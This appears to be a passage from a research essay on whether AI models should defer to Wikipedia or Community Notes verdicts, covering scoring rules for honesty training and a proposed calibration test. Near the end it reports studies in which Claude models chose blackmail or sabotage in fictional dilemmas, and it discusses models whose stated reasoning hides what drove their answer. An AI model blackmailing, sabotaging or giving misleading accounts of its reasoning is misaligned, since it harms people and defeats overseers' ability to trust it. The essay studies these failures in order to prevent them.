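### One way of answering for millions of users

Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because how it responds is more like a policy than an individual choice. If all of them ask about the dam, they may all get the same wrong answer.

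A company can change what millions of people read by editing one instruction, which is a reason to limit the developer's influence. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line days later, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. But outsiders would struggle to detect a slant that came from training. If a model followed a public procedure, they could at least compare its answers with the procedure's verdicts.

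However, the developer still chooses the procedure and the exceptions. For example, Grok and X belong to the same company, and X's software now writes more than half of the published notes, so having Grok defer to Community Notes would hardly limit that company's power. Deference restrains a developer only if someone else controls the procedure and the developer publishes its rules for departing from the procedure's verdicts.

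Anyone can inspect the talk page behind a Wikipedia article, but a user can't tell from the answer alone whether the model followed last week's wording or a version from two years ago. She can check only if the model provides a link and a date.

One user shouldn't be able to change a model's well-supported answer just by repeating herself. Deference could help prevent this, but a model can also prevent it without deferring to anyone, by changing its estimate only when the user offers new evidence. Deference may also create a new weakness. Most of the models in Kumar and Chopra's experiment gave up many correct answers when a supposedly verified source contradicted them. A user could paste in an invented verdict, so a model that defers has to look up the verdict itself.

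The most serious objection to deference is that it spreads one community's mistakes. But a model relying on its own judgment spreads its own mistakes just as widely, and a model that looks up the current article can benefit as soon as an editor corrects it. This is a good reply for any single model, provided the community is more accurate than the model.

The argument for deference is less convincing when many models defer to the same community. Suppose that three popular models are each wrong about 10% of a set of yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent. All three will be wrong about the same claim only 0.1% of the time. If they all adopt the verdicts of a community that is wrong 5% of the time, each model becomes more accurate, but all three are now wrong about the same 5% of claims, and comparing their answers won't reveal those errors. Real models share much of their training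 data, so they already make many of the same mistakes and have less independence to lose. Even so, the calculation is a reason for each model to keep its own estimate and mention serious disagreement with the community's verdict.

Deference also gives people more reason to manipulate a procedure. Someone who controlled a few Wikipedia articles could mislead every user of every model that deferred to them. A model that weighs the verdict against other evidence limits this damage. Suppose an attacker obtains a verdict of "false" with an apparent likelihood ratio of 9, while the model's own evidence favours "true" by 20 to 1. The model is still 69% confident that the claim is true. If it had no evidence of its own and started at 50%, the verdict would make it 90% confident in the wrong answer. Ignoring procedures wouldn't make the model safe either, because an attacker can also fill the web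 with misleading pages, which may be easier than getting false claims past editors who oppose them.

A company may like "Wikipedia says" because it can blame someone else for a mistake, but this evasion is a fault in the wording, and the second clause described above would fix it. The real difficulty is that a model's stated view may influence too many people. Askell and colleagues worry about this and want Claude to favour approaches that help people reason for themselves, though it may still share views and call some claims false. In a factual dispute, showing the evidence with an estimate addresses that concern better than withholding the estimate.

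### Three invented answers

The first example is a rumour, posted an hour ago, that a bridge has collapsed. The post has no published note. A user asks whether it is true, adding that somebody would surely have corrected it by now if it were false. The model finds no report from the local press, and the highway agency's website doesn't mention the bridge.

Suppose the model initially gave the rumour a 30% chance of being true, and that a real collapse would have produced a findable report within an hour about half the time. The lack of reports then raises the probability that the rumour is false from 70% to about 82%. The lack of a note changes almost nothing. Some of the people asking may be about to drive across the bridge, so the answer should also tell them how to check:

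"I can't find any report of a collapse, so this is probably false. But posts this new often have no note, whether they're true or false, so I'd check with the highway agency before driving."

A user may also dispute a stable scientific statement, such as Wikipedia's statement that most peptic ulcers come from a bacterium or from painkillers like ibuprofen. The user insists that stress is the main cause and points out that doctors were wrong about ulcers for decades.

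She is right about the history, and the model should say so. Her disagreement doesn't mean that empirical consensus is lacking, so the model has no reason to present stress as one of two competing views. It also shouldn't rely on Wikipedia's authority, which she has already rejected. The evidence that persuaded doctors is more useful:

"Doctors did get this wrong for decades, but they changed their minds because curing the infection heals most of these ulcers and usually stops them coming back, which we wouldn't expect if stress were the main cause."

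If a user repeats her claim that stress causes her ulcers, the model should give the same answer as before. If she presents a large new trial, the model should read it and may need to change its estimate. If she asks how to manage the stress that causes her ulcers, the model should correct the premise before giving advice, because she might otherwise leave an infection untreated.

The last case is a dispute about classification. In an invented country, soldiers removed the president on the supreme court's orders. Nobody disputes these events or the court's power to give such orders. After a long discussion, Wikipedia's editors titled the article "2024 coup". A user asks whether it was a coup.

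More research into the events wouldn't settle this. The model can still be confident about what follows from each definition, and it can report the editors' choice without presenting it as a discovery:

"It was a coup if the word covers any removal of a leader by the army, as Wikipedia's editors decided, but not if a coup has to be illegal, because the court had the power to order the removal."

The user's purpose may determine which definition matters. If she wants to know whether a law suspending foreign aid after a coup applies, the model should use that law's definition and give a direct answer, whatever the Wikipedia article is titled. If she is writing a history essay, both definitions may be worth discussing. The model shouldn't treat every proposed definition as equally serious. If only the new government's spokesmen used the narrower one, the model should say so.

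## Using verdicts in honesty training

A model needs both the editors' verdict and its own estimate to tell a user "Wikipedia gives 40, but I think the higher figure is more likely". Honesty training can use community verdicts in three ways, and only some of them teach a model to distinguish the verdict from its own estimate.

### Three designs

Suppose a developer has collected thousands of disputed claims, along with Wikipedia's settled wording on each. One claim is that a dam collapse killed more than 50 people, but the death toll in the Wikipedia article is 40.

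In the answer-key design, the verdict counts as the correct answer. The model reads the claim and some search results, then gives a probability that the claim is true, and a program marks that probability against the article. If the model finds the court record with 65 names and gives a probability of 90%, it loses marks. Rewards built on Wikipedia articles work roughly this way.

In the evidence design, the verdict is part of the model's input. The program scores the model's probability against what later turned out to be true, as established by a public inquiry, for example. Suppose that, for one kind of claim, editors reject 450 of every 500 false claims and 50 of every 500 true ones. When the other evidence is evenly balanced, 90% of the claims they reject are false, so the model scores best by giving a rejected claim a 90% probability of being false. After enough examples, the model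 can learn to treat a rejection as evidence of falsehood with a likelihood ratio of 9, without being given the number. It can also learn a different ratio for another topic.

In the reporting design, the developer asks about the verdict itself, such as what death toll the article gave on a certain date and whether the editors had agreed on it, and the program checks the answer against the archived page. This works even for value judgements, because the editors' decision is on record whether or not the claim has a true answer. But training a model only in this way doesn't teach it how many people died.

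The evidence and reporting designs work well together because the first trains the model's own estimate and the second trains its attribution. The answer-key design conflates the two by teaching the model to predict the editors' verdict when the user has asked about the dam.

### Learning the wrong probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking stated probabilities so that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability she actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score:

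Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If a claim has a probability t of being true and the model states q, its expected score is

t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q² = (q − t)² + t(1 − t)

The model can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when q equals t. For a claim that is 80% likely to be true, the expected score is 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.20 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Some reasonable-looking rules don't favor the accurate probability. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%, so training would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

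In the answer-key design, the outcome is whether the verdict accepts the claim, so the Brier score rewards the model for stating the probability of that. Suppose a claim is 95% likely to be true, and verdicts err 40% of the time at random. The verdict accepts the claim if the claim is true and the verdict is right, or if the claim is false and the verdict is wrong:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59

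However many examples it sees, the model learns to say 59%, which is a calibrated estimate of whether the editors will accept the claim. By the same calculation, it would give 41% to a claim that is 5% likely to be true. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would miss the problem, because the model still leans the right way on both claims. Users would notice that it sounded unsure about nearly everything.

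If the developer knows the error rate e, she can recover the probability of the claim from the learned probability p:

probability that the claim is true = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here that is 0.19 divided by 0.20, or 95%. If the procedure wrongly accepts false claims at a rate a and wrongly rejects true ones at a different rate b, the formula becomes (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

When verdicts are often wrong, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the developer put the rate at 35% instead of 40%, she would get 80% instead of 95%. At 41% she would get 100%, and at 42% she would get 106%, which is impossible. If verdicts erred half the time, they would carry no information, and no formula could correct for the errors. A wrong assumption about the error rate matters less when verdicts are more accurate. If they err 10% of the time and the developer assumes 5%, the corrected figure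 is 90% instead of 95%.

Systematic errors are harder to correct. Suppose the 40% arises because editors are always wrong about claims from one country's press and always right about everything else, and the model can distinguish the two groups. For a claim from that press that is 95% likely to be true, the model learns to output 5%, and the formula turns this into −175%. For an equally likely claim from elsewhere, the formula gives 275%. A developer would notice these impossible probabilities but might not notice the effect of a milder pattern. If editors err 45% of the time on one topic, the model learns to output 54.5% for a claim that is 95% likely to be true, and the formula raises this to a believable but wrong 72.5%.

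The remedy is to measure the error rate separately for each kind of claim, which requires knowing the truth about some claims of each kind. The correction is therefore most useful to a developer who knows the truth about a few hundred claims, enough to estimate the error rates, and has many thousands of verdicts to train on.

She can't rely on a separate lie detector to catch the mistakes. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system honest if it says only what it believes and truthful if it says only what is true. They warn that rewarding an honest system for stating a falsehood gives it an incentive to believe the falsehood. The answer-key design creates this incentive wherever the verdict is wrong, because a model that believed whatever the editors decided would match the answer key and pass the lie detector.

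### Training for calibration

Ordinary grading doesn't encourage a model to admit doubt. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, cite a proof by Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, since "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. One remedy is to make the model state its confidence and subtract the Brier score from its mark:

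reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability s of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is s − s(1 − s), which is s². An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one that is 60% likely has 0.36. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it. Damani and colleagues trained reasoning models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Calibration improved without a loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. If verdicts were the answer key, however, the same reward would train the model to report how likely its answer is to match the editors' verdict, which may differ from how likely it is to be true.

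Teaching a model to decline questions may not teach it calibration. Şenol and colleagues gave 14 models 3,000 questions that they had little or no chance of answering from memory, such as questions about invented people or events after their training ended. A combined score from 0 to 1 rewarded models for declining to answer, for avoiding unhedged false answers, and for matching confidence to accuracy when they did answer. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.81, although nearly all of them could find information that a document contained. Models that declined more often weren't reliably better calibrated, but 14 models are too few to settle whether the two are related.

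This benchmark can't detect excessive caution, because a model that declined every question would get full marks on the first two parts. Training on contested claims should therefore include plenty that the available evidence settles, so that a model can't do well just by calling everything disputed.

### Where independent truth can come from

The evidence design needs outcomes that don't depend on the verdict. If the people who determine those outcomes consult Wikipedia, the developer is unknowingly using the answer-key design.

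Records settle many disputes. The county's official results showed that the rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes was false, and a court file or a newly opened archive can settle a dispute over a death toll. When the developer turns such a case into a training example, she should show the model only the information that was available when the community reached its verdict. If she includes the later record, the model will learn to take the answer from it instead of learning how far to trust the verdict.

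Forecasts provide another check, because the model can't have memorised an outcome that hasn't happened yet. People who disagree about whether a factory has secretly closed should also disagree about how much it will ship next quarter, and we can compare their forecasts with the shipping figures when they come out. But the outcome tests only what was forecast. For example, we could use a court's ruling on genocide in Gaza to score a prediction of that ruling, but not to settle whether Wikipedia chose the right definition.

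A reversed verdict shows that a community was wrong at least once, unless the facts changed in between, but it doesn't show which verdict was wrong. The disappearance of a displayed Community Note is particularly weak evidence of an error, since a change in who was rating may explain it. The correction of Wikipedia's account of the Warsaw camp is a much better training example, because it rested on historians' evidence. Even good reversals are a biased sample, since the original verdict was wrong in every one. A model trained only on them would learn to expect the editors to be wrong, so the developer also needs verdicts that survived equally serious challenges.

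Researchers can also plant errors. They might add 200 false statements and 200 true ones to a private copy of an encyclopedia and ask experienced editors to review it. If the editors rejected 150 of the false statements and 10 of the true ones, a rejection would have a likelihood ratio of 15. Doing this on live Wikipedia would mislead readers and waste volunteers' time. Planted errors are probably easier to remove than real ones, because nobody has a political reason to defend them.

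All these methods favour claims that somebody can settle, and communities may do best on those claims. Evans and colleagues describe a system that could reduce this bias, in which software checks most statements and a few are investigated exhaustively, perhaps by a panel of experts. A developer could choose disputes at random for such investigations and train on the results. These would still be verdicts, but more careful ones, and random selection would avoid favouring easy cases. The developer could also train the model on disputes that were resolved within a month and test it on ones that took years. If it stayed well calibrated on the slow ones, there would be some reason to trust it on disputes that are still open.

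The Predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues could work without truth labels for most claims, because it would estimate the probability that each claim is true from records of what people have claimed. More computing power would bring its estimates closer to the ideal probability given its data, but couldn't make up for misleading data. Bengio and colleagues haven't built a complete system, so it isn't yet known how well a model could learn how reliable a community is from such records.

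Independent truth is most available for claims about checkable events. Large trials answer some unsettled scientific questions, but others, such as the origin of COVID-19, may never be answered. A dispute about classification has a checkable answer only once someone fixes the definition, as when a court decides whether the removal of a president triggers a law on foreign aid. Value judgements have no such answer, so the reporting design is the only one of the three that makes sense for them. Training the model's confidence on verdicts would teach it to present a community's approval as fact.

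Some facts about an unsettled dispute can be checked. Evans and colleagues give the example of minimum wages, whose effect on employment may be impossible to establish to everyone's satisfaction. A model can still accurately report surveys of what economists think about it, and developers could score those reports for accuracy without deciding what the effect is.

### Rewards based on approval

Li and colleagues propose training note writers on raters' feedback, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. This is a version of the answer-key design in which the answer is a predicted helpfulness score. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. The feedback usually comes from a small group of paid labellers, but Li and colleagues would use X's much larger and more varied group of raters.

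Predicted approval is a sensible way to choose between two accurate drafts, but it is dangerous when drafts differ in accuracy. If an accurate draft is predicted to score 0.42 and a smoother draft with a false detail 0.48, the false one gets the higher reward. Raters might catch the error if they opened the source, but a reward model trained on past ratings will miss the errors they usually miss. Li and colleagues suggest having two AI systems debate a note for the raters, one attacking its sources and reasoning and the other defending it. This could make the ratings more accurate, provided the attacker can find evidence the note writer missed.

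They also expect that a writer that only maximised its score would settle on one bland, inoffensive style, and they propose extra rewards for new kinds of framing or research. Neither suggestion ties the reward to truth. A developer could do that by checking a random sample of notes against independent evidence and scoring accuracy separately, so that a high helpfulness score couldn't make up for a low accuracy score.

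The proposal contained no experiment, and later evidence about AI notes mostly concerns approval. In Li and Bakker's field test, the AI writer did especially well on health and conspiracy theories but had little or no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They suggest that it works best on topics with established authoritative sources. Approval is also most likely to follow accuracy on those topics.

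*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies training on community feedback to research, using citations to measure what scientists prefer. The community's preference is a reasonable target because the aim is to learn scientific taste. It would be a poor target for a model that had to judge whether a paper's findings were true, since scientists also cite papers to refute them.

### Institutions that judge what AI says

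Evans and colleagues want institutions that assess whether AI systems avoid what they call negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some of these institutions would rule on individual statements when somebody challenged them, and others would certify whole systems. For example, a sales bot might claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. The claim would be negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have said something more accurate about the hat.

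For disputes that the evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfidence. A model would be penalised for stating flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it added that many people read the evidence differently. This is better than using the verdict as an answer key, because the institution limits how confident a model may sound without dictating its conclusion. The risk is that models would add a caveat to every sentence, though Evans and colleagues expect that users would find this irritating and choose systems that avoided it.

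Evaluators also need to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Otherwise they must either penalise claims they can't check, which loses the benefit of the system's knowledge, or take those claims on trust. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions, but this is no longer true, so evaluators will increasingly need help from AI systems they have reason to trust.

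The greatest danger is capture. Evans and colleagues describe how a political faction might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would then become precedents for later ones. The institution might also use AI systems that had passed its own earlier tests, which would help preserve the bias. Training models on the rulings would spread the bias to them, and those models might go on to assess others.

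The proposed safeguards are sensible. Rulings should rest on evidence instead of precedent, and evaluators should keep reviewing them. A model should be free to contradict the institution if it tells users it is doing so. Where possible, evaluators should withdraw a penalty for a claim that turns out to be true. If the model has already been trained, this may mean retraining it, so developers would need to record which rulings they had used.

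Evans and colleagues also consider having several institutions, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia. A faction would find it harder to control many scattered, anonymous participants than one panel of judges. But with more institutions, a faction is more likely to capture at least one, and a decentralised procedure can fail when few people take part, as happened at the Croatian Wikipedia. A developer who trained on rulings from several institutions could at least check whether any of them made errors that all favoured the same side.

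### A proposed test

None of the three designs guarantees that a model will weigh verdicts correctly. The test proposed below, which uses invented numbers, would vary the verdict and the other evidence separately and measure whether the model's confidence changes in proportion to the strength of each. Kumar and Chopra kept a wrong answer fixed while changing who endorsed it, but this test also needs correct endorsements and evidence of known strength.

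Researchers could write claims about an imaginary town, so that the model cannot rely on memorised facts. In the prompt, they would state that half of such claims are false and describe a panel that rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the claim being false. A separate instrument would give favourable readings for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a favourable reading would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim being true. The table shows the probability that three kinds of model would assign to a claim being false.

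| What the model sees | Weighs both | Adopts the verdict | Ignores the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Panel rejects the claim | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| Instrument supports the claim | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 69% | 99% | 20% |

The measure of proportion is

response = log(odds after ÷ odds before) ÷ log(likelihood ratio)

A response of 1 is correct, 0 means that the evidence did not change the model's probability, and anything above 1 is an overreaction. If the rejection moves a model from 50% to 75%, the odds triple. They should have risen by a factor of 9, which is 3 × 3, so the response is one half. A model that moves from 50% to 99% has a response of about 2.1. Researchers would calculate the response to the instrument in the same way, and average it over many wordings because a model's stated probabilities are noisy.

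In some versions, the panel would merely have copied the instrument's reading, so its verdict should add no further evidence. Others would replace the factual claim with a value judgement, and for these the model should report the panel's decision correctly without treating it as evidence about a fact.

Running the test before and after training would directly compare the three designs. The noisy-label calculation suggests that answer-key training would make models respond too much to verdicts and too little to everything else. Training on later-established truth should move both responses towards 1. Training in accurate reporting alone should improve the model's account of the panel's decision and leave its confidence roughly unchanged.

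### Whether trained honesty carries over

A model could pass this test by learning a narrow habit, such as discounting imaginary panels. Developers want it to learn the underlying principle so that it can also evaluate procedures it has never seen. The closest evidence comes from experiments on misconduct.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. But training directly on test-like cases didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits.

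Training worked better on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Although these conversations were quite unlike the test, misconduct on the test fell almost to zero, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

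This suggests training a model to explain why a particular verdict deserves weight, for example because the editors checked a source that the newspapers had missed. The model may learn less from examples that show only the right percentage. But Kutasov and colleagues measured actions, not confidence in facts, so the parallel is a reason to try the method but not evidence that it works.

They also found that models learned new facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. It might be worth using documents to teach models how often different procedures err. After training, models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which makes their beliefs harder to measure. A test of honesty should therefore ask for the same probability in several ways.

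Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. They beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for honesty training in general, but the agents had public benchmarks to work toward. For many contested claims, there are no agreed answers from which to build a benchmark.

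In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, also improved on new subjects and on prompts that pressed it to adopt a bad character. The results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

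Lindsey (2026), who studies models' internal workings at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over and others didn't. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model which weighs Wikipedia's verdicts well will do the same with a court judgment or a Community Note. They should keep some procedures and topics out of training and test the model on those.

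Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal what it has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Such a model might cite a court record in its explanation even though the verdict determined its answer. Changing the verdict while keeping the court record fixed would expose this regardless of the explanation, because the answer would change too.
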